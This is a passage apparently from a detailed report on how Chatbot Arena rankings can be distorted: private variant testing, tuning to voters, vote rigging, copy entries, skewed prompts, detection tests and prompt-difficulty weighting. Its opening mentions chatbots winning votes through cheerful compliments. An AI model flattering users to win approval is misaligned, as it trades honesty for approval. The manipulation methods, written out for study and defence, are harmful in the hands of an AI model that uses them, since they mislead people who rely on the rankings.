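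Fresh votes don't remove the other 29 points in the example with ten different variants, because new voters have the same tastes as the old ones and will also prefer the chosen variant. LMArena would call this a real improvement, and for the people who vote on Arena it is. Whether anyone else benefits depends on why voters preferred the variant. The score doesn't show whether it won by explaining code more clearly, which makes it better for most users, or by giving cheerful compliments, which may make it worse for them.

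LMArena also denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that since January 2025 it had tested nine for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Some of Cohere's nine were the study's own experiments, and Cohere had never tested private variants before. A uniform rule also favours developers with more models to enter, because a university group that trains one model a year can't pick the best of 27.

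Each side has a point about whether the policy was secret. On 1 March 2024, LMArena had published rules for testing unreleased models. But in its reply it promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that all developers could test several variants, so the earlier rules can't have made this clear. A small developer that read them could easily have assumed it was allowed to test only one.

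### The rules now in force

The policy that Arena last updated on 30 April 2026 addresses several of these complaints:

- Any developer may test several variants before a release, as far as Arena's capacity allows. There is no fixed limit.
- A private test runs until the score is stable, with at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws the variant. Arena gives the results to the developer and removes the variant from the site.
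- If the developer later releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough fresh votes have come in.
- A developer may launch a model on Arena up to two weeks before its general release, but must confirm in writing that the two versions will be identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena takes the model off the ranking and evaluates it again.
- A ranked model must stay available for at least 30 days.
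- Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena will publish the score.

The written confirmation directly addresses the Llama 4 episode and is probably the most useful change. The preliminary label applies more broadly than LMArena promised in 2025, when it planned to use one only if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. But the new policy is vaguer, since it requires "enough" votes instead of the 2,000 fresh votes promised earlier, and is unclear about whether votes from the private test then stop counting.

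Singh and colleagues asked Arena to adopt two stricter rules. Arena would publish every private score permanently, even for variants the developer never releases, and would limit how many variants a developer can test, for example to three at a time. Arena has adopted neither. It has a reasonable argument against publishing every score, because developers might then stop bringing early versions to the site, and visitors like trying them. Willison also says the previews are popular, although he was surprised by how many there had been.

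A compromise would be to publish only the number of variants behind each release. Readers could then use the table above to estimate how much of a new score might be luck, and would know whether a leading model was the best of two candidates or of 27. At present they can't tell, even from the published data, because LMArena removed the private battles before releasing it, as Singh and colleagues found.

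### Entering several similar models in public

A developer can also enter several nearly identical models on the leaderboard. Fresh votes don't solve this, because each entry's score still varies by chance and the developer can advertise whichever one ranks highest. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first, but if one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

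Hays and colleagues used Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 to estimate the effect of adding copies of a model. They treated the published scores as the true ones, added up to five copies of each model in turn and simulated the votes. Some models rose seven places or more with a single copy. The gains were larger in rankings with few votes, such as those for coding and expert prompts, and for models whose scores were close to many others. But the researchers compared only raw ranks, and most of the places gained meant very little given the margins of error.

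One proposed remedy is to make each developer rank its own models in advance. A model's final score is the lowest among its own score and the scores of the models the developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of the same model and ranks copy 1 first. If copy 1 scores 1,500 and copy 2 scores 1,508 by luck, copy 2 drops to 1,500, so the developer gains nothing from the extra entry. If copy 1 scores 1,508 by luck instead, it keeps that score, but it would have had the same chance of getting it without copy 2.

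Hays and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the rule. A developer might have a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one that could lead the ranking of open models. If the developer ranks them honestly and the closed model gets an unluckily low score, the open model's score falls too, so the developer has a reason to put the open model first. One solution is to apply the rule separately within each ranking. Another is to ignore the developer's order when the votes clearly separate two models.

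### What developers and Arena stand to gain

Rules like these are necessary because a high ranking is valuable. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that customers, investors and technology companies take the rankings seriously. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, a paper for the ICML conference, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) model the situation as a Stackelberg game, where one side moves first and the others respond. Each developer's model has a true quality that nobody can observe directly. The benchmark's organiser sets the rules, and the developers then decide how much effort to put into improvements that raise only the benchmark score.

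Competition gives developers a reason to tune to the leaderboard. Suppose two companies have models with equal scores, and each can use a month's work either to tune its model for the leaderboard, which adds 20 points to the score, or to improve it generally, which adds 10. Each company will rank better if it tunes, whatever the other does. If both tune, they stay tied and users miss a month of general improvement, but a company that stopped tuning on its own would fall behind.

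The organiser can discourage tuning by reducing how much it raises a chatbot's score. Style control did this for padding answers to make them longer. Sharing fewer conversations with developers would also help, although developers use those conversations to make real improvements too. The model in *Leaderboard Incentives* assumes that effort aimed at the benchmark does nothing for quality. This assumption fits fixed tests better than arenas, because a chatbot tuned to please Arena's voters may please other people as well.

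Arena has its own incentives because it earns money from some of the developers it ranks, as credit-rating agencies do from the companies whose bonds they rate. In September 2025 it began selling detailed analyses of how models perform with its visitors. Constantin reports that by June 2026 the service's annualized revenue had reached $100 million, more than three times the December figure.

Developers that pay for Arena's service may learn more about what voters want than those that can't afford it. This is a more realistic worry than developers buying higher scores, as Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data. Arena also has less reason to limit private testing if its best customers like it. Singh and colleagues collected their data before the service began, so the data can't show whether paying customers do better. An outside audit of the private tests would be the obvious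 way to find out.

### Keeping a small arena fair

An organisation that runs its own arena can easily make the same mistakes, even when no developer is involved. Someone who knows one model well may try ten sets of instructions for it and enter the best, while the rival model gets the default settings. The familiar model then benefits from both luck and tuning. The organisation should give every model the same number of attempts, or at least report how many each one had.

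An organisation that tests several chatbot set-ups by blind vote should repeat the final comparison with fresh votes. If the best of ten set-ups wins 60% of 150 votes in the trial, some of that lead is probably luck, and another 150 votes, counted separately, will give a fairer estimate. If a department that took no part in the trial casts the new votes, they will also test whether the set-up suits anyone besides the people who chose it.

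Suppliers shouldn't see the votes before the decision, even if they offer to optimise their model for the organisation. The contract should name the exact version that won.

### Compared with a fixed test

A model that has memorised the answers to a fixed test can get full marks every time it takes the test. Obtaining a month of Arena prompts gives a developer a much smaller advantage, which shrinks as visitors' interests change. The developer's model keeps winning only if people prefer its answers to new requests over a rival's.

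Arena evaluation is therefore much better at resisting memorisation, but it has no comparable defence against developers who tune their models to voters' tastes. In some ways it makes such tuning easier, since developers receive real prompts, can test variants on the same public that will later rank them, and get the results in private. A fixed test with secret questions reveals less to developers, provided its organisers limit the number of attempts. A company reading the text ranking can reasonably assume that the leading models didn't get there by recalling stored answers, but not that its own staff would also rank them highest, since staff may want different things from the voters the developers have studied.

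## Guarding against manipulated votes, prompts and entries

People can manipulate an arena ranking by voting dishonestly, flooding the site with prompts that suit one model, or entering extra models. These tactics can work even if the site hides the models' names and calculates the scores correctly, because a model's score also depends on votes about other models.

### How a third model changes the order of two others

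A Bradley–Terry ranking works much like the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for pairs drawn equally often. In a Borda election, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it.

Suppose voters prefer model B to model A by 52 votes to 48, which puts B 14 points ahead. Model C then enters and loses to A by 80 votes to 20 and to B by 60 to 40. A now has 128 wins and B has 112, so A leads by 39 points, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. If someone enters a copy of C that gets the same results, A's lead grows to 69 points.

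B's supporters can put B back in first place without changing any votes that involve B, by voting for C whenever it meets A. If they turn 17 of A's 80 wins over C into defeats, A drops to 111 wins and B leads with 112.

Adding C changed the order because A did much better against C than its result against B would predict. If the votes fitted the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, adding C would leave the gap between A and B unchanged, apart from luck. Some misfit is normal because real models have particular strengths and weaknesses, but dishonest voting works even when there is no misfit.

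*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites research that documents both strategic voting and strategic nomination by politicians in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count for some elections.

### How far simulated attacks moved models

Fleisig and colleagues tested three kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models. They added votes, prompts or entries to the data and recalculated the ranking, without changing the live site.

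| Manipulation | Most they added | Largest rise | How common large rises were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest votes, calculating the best choice each time | 10,000 votes | 20 places | 23 models rose more than ten places |
| Dishonest votes, following a simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places | 21 models rose more than ten places |
| Skewed prompts | 10,000 battles | 15 places | Not stated |
| Added entries | 10 copies of one model | 15 places | Most rises were one to seven places |
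| Added entries, then skewed prompts | Both of the above | 45 places | Nine models rose more than ten places |

Voters can raise a model's rank with honest votes if they choose prompts that favour it. Someone who knows that a model is unusually good at Hungarian can write only in Hungarian and vote sincerely. In the simulation, this raised the model Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. Choosing prompts by traits such as creativity or maths raised models by up to 14 places, and would be harder to notice than a large number of Hungarian prompts.

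The 15-place rise is probably an overestimate, however. Fleisig and colleagues created the extra prompts by copying existing battles, and a language needed only 20 battles to qualify. Copying those 20 battles thousands of times preserves any luck a model had in them, whereas thousands of new battles would even it out. The rises did tend to be larger for models whose best language had few battles.

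The added entries would also be hard to arrange. A model in this dataset has about 3,600 battles on average, so visitors would have to supply roughly 36,000 more for ten copies. A developer would need a suitable model to copy, and couldn't enter a rival's closed model. The 45-place rise, which relies on both methods, is an extreme case.

Counting the places a model moves can also exaggerate the size of a change, because the easiest models to move were generally just below a cluster of others.

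### How many votes an attack takes

The results for dishonest votes assume that the attacker can identify the models behind the answers. Fleisig and colleagues tested this assumption separately on ten models. For most of the open-weight models, more than 80% of identifications were correct, but for OpenAI's closed models only 40–50% were, compared with 25% for random guessing. Skewing prompts or adding entries doesn't require identifying the models.

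The number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. If 10,000 dishonest votes can distort a ranking based on 100,000 votes, a similar change to Arena's text ranking, which has 9.2 million, would take about 920,000. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the scaling tests, which went only up to 200,000 votes. Still, Arena's smaller rankings are clearly easier targets than its main one.

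A new model's score rests on few votes, even in a large ranking. Against equal opponents, a model with 1,000 votes needs about 30 extra wins to gain ten points, while one with 84,000 votes needs about 2,500. New models also appear more often. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) sent 100 prompts to the site in October 2024, and 20% of the answers came from the Yi-Lightning models, which launched two days later. An attack therefore needs the fewest votes around a launch, when a high place is also most useful for publicity.

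Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with members of Arena's team on *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, which reports earlier simulations using a log of about 1.7 million Arena votes. They estimated that raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first would take 3,127 dishonest votes. Collecting those votes would take about 206,000 battles, because the simulated attacker voted only when Claude seemed to be one of the two models.

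An attacker can avoid most of this waiting by voting on other pairs as well, as B's supporters did in the example. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested both approaches on six small models. With 20,000 battles, voting only on pairs that included the promoted model raised its rank by about four places on average, while voting on every pair raised it by about ten. Voting on every pair requires the attacker to recognise many models. When half the battles included models the attacker could not identify, the gain dropped to between four and six places.

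In January 2025 Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking this way. This is weak evidence that there had been none, because a careful attack would look much like ordinary voting.

### Careless votes

Some visitors may click a button at random to see the models' names, though nobody knows how many real votes are careless. Zhao and colleagues simulated such votes by replacing 10% of the votes in a public Arena dataset with random ones. Of the three models they checked, Llama-2-13B rose five places, Mistral-7B fell five, and Llama-2-7B stayed where it was.

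Random votes shrink the gaps between models without favouring any of them, so the changes in rank were probably due to chance. The dataset has only about 1,800 votes per model, which gives a margin of error of about 16 points, and many models in the middle of the list have similar scores. Collecting more votes would prevent most of these chance changes, but a dishonest campaign can cast more votes as the ranking grows.

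Removing careless votes is difficult because careful voters also disagree with each other. Zhao and colleagues had four committed computer science students rate answers to open-ended questions, with clear instructions and unlimited time. Their agreement ranged from −12 to 27, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. A site that discarded voters for disagreeing with the majority would also discard many careful ones.

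Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each person's ranking of the models with other people's, since rankings vary less than single votes. They also suggest asking voters for a written reason. Both methods are realistic in an office, where each person may cast dozens of votes, but the average Arena voter has cast fewer than four, and asking for reasons would drive many visitors away.

### Logins, bot checks and voting limits

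Since a site can't stop a determined attacker completely, Huang, Nasr and colleagues judge defences by how much they raise the cost of an attack:

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{battle}} + c_{\text{setup}}$$

Here *N* is the number of battles the attacker needs, and *m* is the number each account can have before the site blocks it. The other terms are the costs of an account, a battle, and the set-up needed to identify the model. With no defences, one account is enough and battles are almost free, so the total is little more than the set-up cost, estimated at $440.

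Requiring logins makes each account harder to get, and voting limits force an attacker to use more accounts. With a limit of 100 battles per account, the 206,000 battles in the Claude example would take 2,060 accounts. But logins may deter honest visitors or, by removing their anonymity, change what they ask. Voting limits also restrict enthusiasts, which may be good because Arena's most active voters cast a large share of its votes. In an office arena, staff already have accounts, so logins have almost no downside.

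Bot checks make each battle more work for an attacker, but they don't stop every bot. Zhao and colleagues used a program to submit their 100 prompts and got past two bot-detection services. They voted "tie" each time to avoid distorting the results. Arena may have improved its checks since then, but stricter checks also slow down honest voters.

Ignoring or down-weighting votes on reused prompts would be a stronger defence. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that it would add about $2.20 to the cost of each battle, or roughly $450,000 in the Claude example. This defence may not stop a developer promoting its own model, because the developer can recognise its model's answers more easily than an outsider can.

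Fleisig and colleagues also recommend limiting how many battles people can view without voting, which would block an attacker who waits for a particular model to appear. However, many ordinary visitors read the answers and leave without voting, and making them vote to continue would probably produce more careless votes.

### Detecting abnormal voters

Voting patterns can also reveal manipulation. Chiang and colleagues compare each new vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models. A vote counts as 1 if it favours the second model of the pair and 0 if it favours the first:

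$$p_i = \frac{1 + \text{number of earlier votes at least as high as the new vote}}{1 + \text{number of earlier votes}}$$

If the second model won 10 of 99 earlier votes, a new vote for it has a *p* of 0.11. The test then combines a person's votes by adding up the logarithms:

$$M = -2\sum_i \ln p_i$$

Ten votes with a *p* of 0.11 each give an *M* of 44. The threshold for ten votes is 35 at the stricter of the two tested settings, so the test would flag this person. The test checks each voter at five random moments, which makes it harder to evade. But the formula as printed detects surprising votes in only one direction, because a vote for the first model always has a *p* of 1.

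Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 normal users and 25 they had picked out as abnormal, for example for typing "hi" 100 times. At the stricter setting, it flagged 13 of the abnormal users (52%) and one normal user. They report a true positive rate of about 90%, but that is the share of flagged users who were abnormal.

The results would look worse on a site where few voters are abnormal. Among 10,000 voters, 100 of them abnormal, the same rates would catch 52 abnormal voters and wrongly flag 396 normal ones. This estimate is rough because the false-alarm rate rests on a single user, but it is a good reason to review flagged votes before deleting them. *SciArena* (2025), which describes an arena for questions about scientific literature, uses the same test.

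Deliberate attackers are harder to detect than people who enter trivial prompts such as "hi". Min and colleagues tried a similar test from Huang, Nasr and colleagues, which looks for people whose votes depart from the usual pattern. It caught crude attacks, but when the attacker mixed in about 20% normal votes, the detection rate fell to 20% and the promoted model kept more than 85% of its gain.

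Attackers can learn what normal votes look like from the public ranking. Huang, Nasr and colleagues therefore suggest adding a little noise to the published scores, so that the site can detect anyone who copies them. More noise makes detection easier but also puts more models in the wrong order, which is a serious drawback for a site that exists to publish a ranking.

Min and colleagues also tested a filter that discards unlikely results, whoever cast the votes. The strictest version ignored any win by a model whose opponent had more than a 70% chance of winning. Attacks using votes on every pair still raised a model by six or seven places. The filter would also distort honest results, because a model that normally wins 75% of its battles against a rival would appear to win all of them.

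### Near-copies and limits on entries

Near-copies can also help a developer through luck alone. Hays and colleagues proved that near-copies can help even if every vote follows the Bradley–Terry formula, but this advantage shrinks as votes accumulate. Extra votes don't remove the kind of advantage that A gained from C's arrival, because it comes from real differences in how models perform against each other.

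Fleisig and colleagues suggest that the site not accept many similar models at once. This takes little effort, but the site has to recognise the copies, and a developer can make that harder by altering each one slightly. Developers may also have good reasons to enter several versions, such as a large model and a cheaper one.

Hays and colleagues propose making developers rank their own models in advance, which doesn't require the site to recognise copies. In their simulations, this reduced the average gain from entering a copy to about zero, though a few models still rose by up to two places. It also made the overall ranking more accurate, even when developers got their own order partly wrong. But a developer could enter copies one after another, placing each new one above the last, until one got a lucky score. A site that adopts the rule would need to restrict such changes.

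An office arena can avoid most of these problems by entering one version of each product it might buy.

### Equal weight for groups of prompts

To counter skewed prompts, Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups, such as languages, and giving each group equal weight. A flood of Hungarian prompts would then no longer increase the influence of Hungarian on the ranking. (Weighting groups can also help control for difficulty.)

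Equal weights make small groups easy to manipulate, however. If a model has won ten of its 20 Hungarian battles, ten dishonest wins raise its Hungarian win rate from 50% to 67%, and that rate would count as much as its English one. It would be safer to set each group's weight in advance according to how much people use it, and to require a minimum number of votes.

Fleisig and colleagues also outline a version of Bradley–Terry in which each additional similar prompt has less influence. They haven't tested it, and measuring the similarity of millions of prompts and answers could take a lot of computation.

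### Harmonic weighting

Another defence is to change how the ranking counts wins. The Pacific island state of Nauru uses a harmonic version of the Borda count, in which a voter's first choice gets one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on, so the order of candidates near the bottom of a ballot matters little. According to research that Fleisig and colleagues cite, people use the same tactics in Nauru as in Kiribati, but with much less success.

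Arena voters don't rank all the models, so Fleisig and colleagues first order the models by their head-to-head results. They then multiply the wins of the model in place *r* by:

$$w = (1-\beta) + \frac{\beta}{r}$$

This is ordinary Bradley–Terry at a *β* of 0 and fully harmonic at 1. They tested five settings against added entries. The last column of the table, calculated from the rank correlations they report, shows how many of the 1,485 pairs of models change order when nobody is cheating.

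| *β* | Largest rise from added entries | Average of each model's best rise | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 0 |
| 0.25 | 14 places | 2.74 places | 5 |
| 0.50 | 10 places | 2.63 places | 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | 40 |
| 1.00 | 12 places | 4.39 places | 110 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer 0.75, which cuts the largest rise from 15 places to eight but slightly increases the average. A setting of 0.5 looks at least as good, because it lowers both figures and changes the order of half as many pairs. The researchers haven't tested the method against dishonest votes or skewed prompts.

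Harmonic weighting also means that scores no longer predict how often one model beats another, and it favours models that are already near the top. Suppose the models in first and tenth place each win half of their battles against each other. At a *β* of 0.75, the leader's wins count fully and the other model's count 0.325 each, so the leader gets 75% of the weighted wins. A site could keep ordinary scores and use the harmonic order only as a check, looking more closely at any model whose place differs a lot between the two.

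Publishing groups of similar models instead of exact ranks, an option Hays and colleagues mention, would sacrifice less accuracy. A developer would gain nothing by moving up within a group, and attackers would have to shift a model's score enough to move it into the next group.

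## Controlling for how hard the prompts are

The mix of prompts can change a ranking even when nobody cheats. Two models that write equally good birthday messages may differ greatly at debugging code, so the gap between their scores depends on how often visitors ask for each task.

### What random pairing controls

Both models in a battle get the same opening prompt, so neither can lose because its prompt was harder. The difficulty of the prompts therefore affects a model's score only if the model does better or worse against its rivals on hard prompts than on easy ones.

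If the site also draws the two models without regard to the prompt, models that are active at the same time get the same mix of prompts on average. Some differences remain by chance, but the published margin of error already covers them. For example, if 30% of all prompts are hard, a model with 1,000 battles will usually get hard prompts in 27% to 33% of them.

The control weakens after the first turn because follow-up messages depend on earlier answers. Most conversations are too short for this to matter much, but votes from single-model chats always come mid-conversation. When Arena started counting these votes in May 2026, it also planned to add those from the previous two months, and warned that the scores of models active at the time might shift slightly.

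Random pairing doesn't control the mix of prompts, which depends on who visits and what they want that day. The mix can also change from month to month, so models from different periods may have faced different mixes.

### How the mix changes a gap

Chiang and colleagues measured how much the gap between GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B varies by topic. They took 30 prompts from each of eight topics, collected both models' answers, and had GPT-4-Turbo pick the better one. The last column of the table converts each win rate to arena points.

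| Topic | GPT-4's win rate | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|
| Game programming in Python | 96.7% | 585 |
| Multi-threading in C and C++ | 86.7% | 325 |
| Database queries in SQL | 73.3% | 176 |
| Poetry | 66.7% | 120 |
| Basic Python | 65.0% | 108 |
| Wordplay and language analysis | 58.3% | 58 |
| Travel plans | 58.3% | 58 |
| Film recommendations | 53.3% | 23 |

Prompts in the same broad category can differ in difficulty. The gap between the two models on basic Python was about the same as on poetry and far smaller than on Python game programming, although both Python topics would count as coding.

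Suppose visitors asked only for game programming (the hard prompts) and film recommendations (the easy ones). If *h* is the share of hard prompts, GPT-4's overall win rate is:

$$p = h\,p_{\text{hard}} + (1-h)\,p_{\text{easy}}$$

When 10% of the prompts are hard, GPT-4 wins 57.7% of battles and leads by about 54 points. Its lead grows to 101 points when 25% are hard. When half are hard, it wins 75% of battles and leads by about 191 points. The two models are the same in each case, and each gap is correct for its mix of prompts.

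The combined gap also differs from the average of the separate gaps. In an even mix, the combined gap is 191 points, while the average of 585 and 23 is 304. Someone who wants a score for their own mix of prompts therefore has to average the win rates and convert the result to a score, rather than average the scores from Arena's category rankings.

With only 30 prompts per topic, the win rate for film recommendations has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so Llama might have been the better model on that topic. GPT-4-Turbo may also have favoured answers from the closely related model. But neither problem could explain the large difference between 53% and 97%.

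### Why easy prompts squeeze the top of a ranking

When two models both answer a prompt well, voters have to choose by style or roughly at random, and the votes tend to split evenly. Every such prompt pulls the overall win rate towards 50%. Suppose model A beats model B 70% of the time on prompts hard enough to separate them, a lead of 147 rating points. If half of all prompts are too easy to do so, A's overall lead falls to 70 points. If 80% are too easy, it falls to 28.

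This affects leading models most. An old, weak model still fails many ordinary requests, so its gap to the leading models stays wide. The leading models fail only on difficult requests, which are a small part of what visitors ask.

Even maths prompts often don't separate models. Jung and colleagues examined 2,143 battles over maths problems with a definite answer, using only cases where two AI judges agreed on whether each reply was correct. Both models were right in 67% of the battles and exactly one was right in 23%, leaving about 10% where both were wrong. So correctness could have decided fewer than a quarter of these votes. When both answers were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, and the two answers tended to differ more in explanation style than randomly paired answers did.

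LMSYS removed some of the easiest prompts in May 2024. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) explains that the site took the most common 0.1% of prompts, mostly greetings in various languages, and kept at most 25 copies of each. This removed 8.6% of all votes. If those votes had split evenly, removing them would turn a 70-point lead into one of about 77. The effect is small because most easy prompts are not duplicates. People can ask for a film recommendation, for example, in many different ways.

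### Separate rankings for hard prompts

The same post introduced a ranking for hard prompts only. An AI model, Llama-3-70B, read over a million prompts and checked each one against seven criteria:

- It asks for a specific output.
- It needs knowledge of a particular field.
- It has several parts, variables or levels of reasoning.
- It requires active problem-solving.
- It requires creativity.
- It requires technical accuracy.
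- It relates to a real-world use.

A prompt counts as hard if it meets at least six of the criteria, and about 20% of the prompts did. "Hello" meets none, and a request for the opening of a story about a man who travels back to the 1930s with his iPhone meets three. A request for the exact ingredients of a nutrient solution for growing lettuce at home meets six. The AI model labels only the prompts, and visitors' votes still decide which answer wins.

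The order of the models changed noticeably on hard English prompts. The small Llama-3-8B, which had been roughly level with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 in the ranking for all English prompts, fell far behind it, and Claude 3 Opus overtook the larger Llama-3-70B. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) reports that Llama 3's win rate fell faster than other models' as prompts met more of the criteria. This steady decline is better evidence for the method than the change in ranking, because it doesn't depend on the cut-off of six.

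But the criteria describe demanding requests, which are not quite the same as difficult ones. "What is cake" meets the real-world criterion. The published examples of hard prompts include a question about the best temperature for an office without windows and a standard integral found in many textbooks. Counting the letter *r* in "strawberry" probably meets only two or three criteria, yet it became popular because models got it wrong.

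In November 2025, LMArena added an expert ranking, which replaces the checklist with a single judgement of whether the prompt reflects expert reasoning. Nearly a third of expert prompts do not qualify as hard. Most of these are advanced but not technical, such as a question about the miscommunication behind a railway incident.

LMArena tested whether harder prompts separate models better. It used the same number of votes for each type of prompt, because small samples spread scores out by chance. The top 30 models spanned 56 points on ordinary prompts, 66 on hard prompts and 84 on expert prompts. The first-place model's expected win rate against the thirtieth is therefore 58% on ordinary prompts and 62% on expert prompts.

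A ranking from expert prompts alone is still less precise than the overall one. The number of votes needed to detect a gap between models falls with the square of the gap's size. Gaps are 1.5 times as wide on expert prompts, so one expert vote is as informative as about 2.25 ordinary votes. But only one vote in 18 is on an expert prompt, so the expert ranking has about an eighth as much power to tell the leading models apart. In November 2025, its top model scored 1501 ±26 and the runner-up 1484 ±17, a lead of 17 points with a margin of error of about 31. The expert ranking is useful to people who ask expert questions, but it does little to help others choose between closely ranked models.

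### How far models move on expert prompts

LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* gives an example where the difference is large. On 1 December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had 1460 points overall and Grok 4.1 had 1465, but on expert prompts Claude had 1545 and Grok had 1440. Based on these scores, Claude was expected to win 49% of their battles overall but 65% on expert prompts.

LMArena describes the shifts as an "expert advantage" of +85 for Claude and −25 for Grok. Each number is hard to interpret on its own because the two rankings have no shared zero point, but the 110-point difference between them doesn't have this problem.

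Luck may have added to Claude Opus 4.5's advantage, however. It was the largest among 139 models, and extreme results usually shrink as votes accumulate. Claude had also joined the ranking only five days earlier. A model with 5,000 votes would have about 275 on expert prompts, and a margin of error of about ±41 by the rule of thumb used earlier. Margins of that size would not explain a gap of 105 points, but they might explain why Claude did better without its "thinking" mode (+85) than with it (+52). Across all 139 models, those that reason at length before answering had a median advantage of +15, compared with −9 for the others.

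LMArena also compared the expert ranking with GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI commissioned from experts. Five models had results on both, and the two rankings agreed on the order of nine of the ten pairs. They disagreed about Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which were only four points apart on expert prompts. The agreement is encouraging, although models ranging from Claude Opus 4.1 down to the much older GPT-4o are not difficult to rank.

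### How reliable the labels are

*Chatbot Arena Categories* (Li, Chiang and colleagues) describes how the site checks the labels its AI models assign. A strong AI model labels 2,000 to 5,000 sample battles. The team then adjusts the instructions for a smaller, cheaper model until its labels mostly match the strong model's, and uses the smaller model to label all the data.

For creative writing, the smaller model matched the reference labels 96.1% of the time, but a program that never applied the label would have matched about 92% of the time, because only about 7.5% of the sample was creative writing. The smaller model found 96.6% of the creative prompts, but a third of the prompts it labelled creative were not, according to the reference. A chatbot's creative writing score would therefore partly reflect its performance on other requests. The reference labels came from another AI model, and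 the procedure makes human checking optional.

Category definitions also change. In October 2025 the site tightened its rule for coding prompts, which had been including text that merely looked like code, and applied the new rule to old votes as well. This keeps the current ranking consistent, but coding scores from September and November 2025 cover different sets of prompts.

Selecting for hard prompts also changes the mix of topics. Software makes up a much larger share of the hard prompts than of the expert ones, so a model can rise in the hard-prompt ranking just by being good at code. Comparing a model's results on hard and easy prompts within one topic would better show whether it handles difficulty well.

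These problems matter less where categories produce similar rankings. In *Chatbot Arena Categories*, the category rankings all correlate fairly strongly with one another. Jung and colleagues found more variation with their 53 narrower categories. Their rankings for applied engineering and home maintenance had correlations above 0.93 with the overall ranking, but data processing had a correlation of only 0.60. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in maths, where it won 138 decisive battles and lost 30. That record is much too good to be luck, even for the most extreme result in a large table.

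### Reweighting the votes to a chosen mix

Instead of discarding the easy prompts, an organiser can keep every vote and change how much it counts. Each vote gets a weight:

$$w_k = \frac{\text{share of group } k \text{ in the mix you want}}{\text{share of group } k \text{ in the votes}}$$

In the example with game programming and films, if 10% of the votes are on hard prompts but half of a company's own requests are hard, each hard vote counts five times and each easy vote 0.56 times. The weighted win rate is then 75%, so the company can calculate the 191-point gap for its own work without collecting new votes.

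The loss is in precision. With 1,000 votes, the 100 votes on hard prompts now determine half of the result. The effective number of votes is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1000^2}{2778} \approx 360$$

The margin of error grows from about ±22 points to ±36, and it grows more when the chosen mix is further from the real one.

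LMArena had this problem when it looked for the best "generalist" by giving occupational fields equal weight. It used only the eight largest of its 23 fields, because heavy weights on small ones would have made the scores too unstable. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1450 ±5, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 1445 ±7. The five-point lead is smaller than its margin of error of about nine, so it was still unclear which model was the best generalist.

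Weighting all fields equally is no more neutral than keeping the natural mix, since hardly anyone divides their time equally between law, medicine, sport and software. Reweighting by field also leaves the difficulty within each field unchanged. If most medical prompts come from people asking about sleep and exercise, the medical score will still mostly reflect those questions, not the ones surgeons would ask, however much weight medicine gets.

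Outsiders can do some of this with the data Arena publishes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that each vote comes with its date, language and task category, but nothing that identifies the voter. Outsiders can therefore reweight the prompts, but can't correct for a few people who voted hundreds of times.

### Predicting a ranking for each prompt

Narrow categories get too few votes to rank models precisely. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that SQL, a language for database queries, accounts for 0.6% of prompts. They estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, which would mean collecting around a million votes in total. Arena now has 9.2 million text votes. At the same share, about 55,000 would be on SQL, but that gives each of the 427 models only about 260 battles, with a typical margin of ±42 points.

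Frick and colleagues therefore trained a language model to predict the ranking from the prompt. It reads a prompt, *z*, and produces one strength for each of 130 chatbots. These go into the usual formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A(z) - \xi_B(z))}}$$

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which each chatbot's strength is the same for every prompt. Training used up to 1.5 million Arena votes and adjusted the language model so that the strengths it predicted made those votes as probable as possible. Votes on Python and spreadsheet formulas can therefore help predict results for SQL, whereas a separate SQL ranking would use only votes on SQL prompts. The language model can predict results for a new prompt without the chatbots having to answer it.

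To rank models for a whole workload, the method predicts the win rates for each prompt, averages them and fits one set of scores to the averages. Frick and colleagues tested this on two categories with plenty of votes, Chinese and maths. A ranking predicted from 100 to 250 prompts matched the ranking from new votes nearly as closely as one calculated from thousands of old votes in the same category. A company could use a few hundred prompts from its own records to decide which models to try first.

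On 41,507 votes kept out of the training data, the method predicted individual results much better than the average ranking did. Its improvement over the average ranking was several times as large as the average ranking's improvement over random guessing. So most of what can be predicted about a vote depends on the prompt, which a single score per model doesn't account for.

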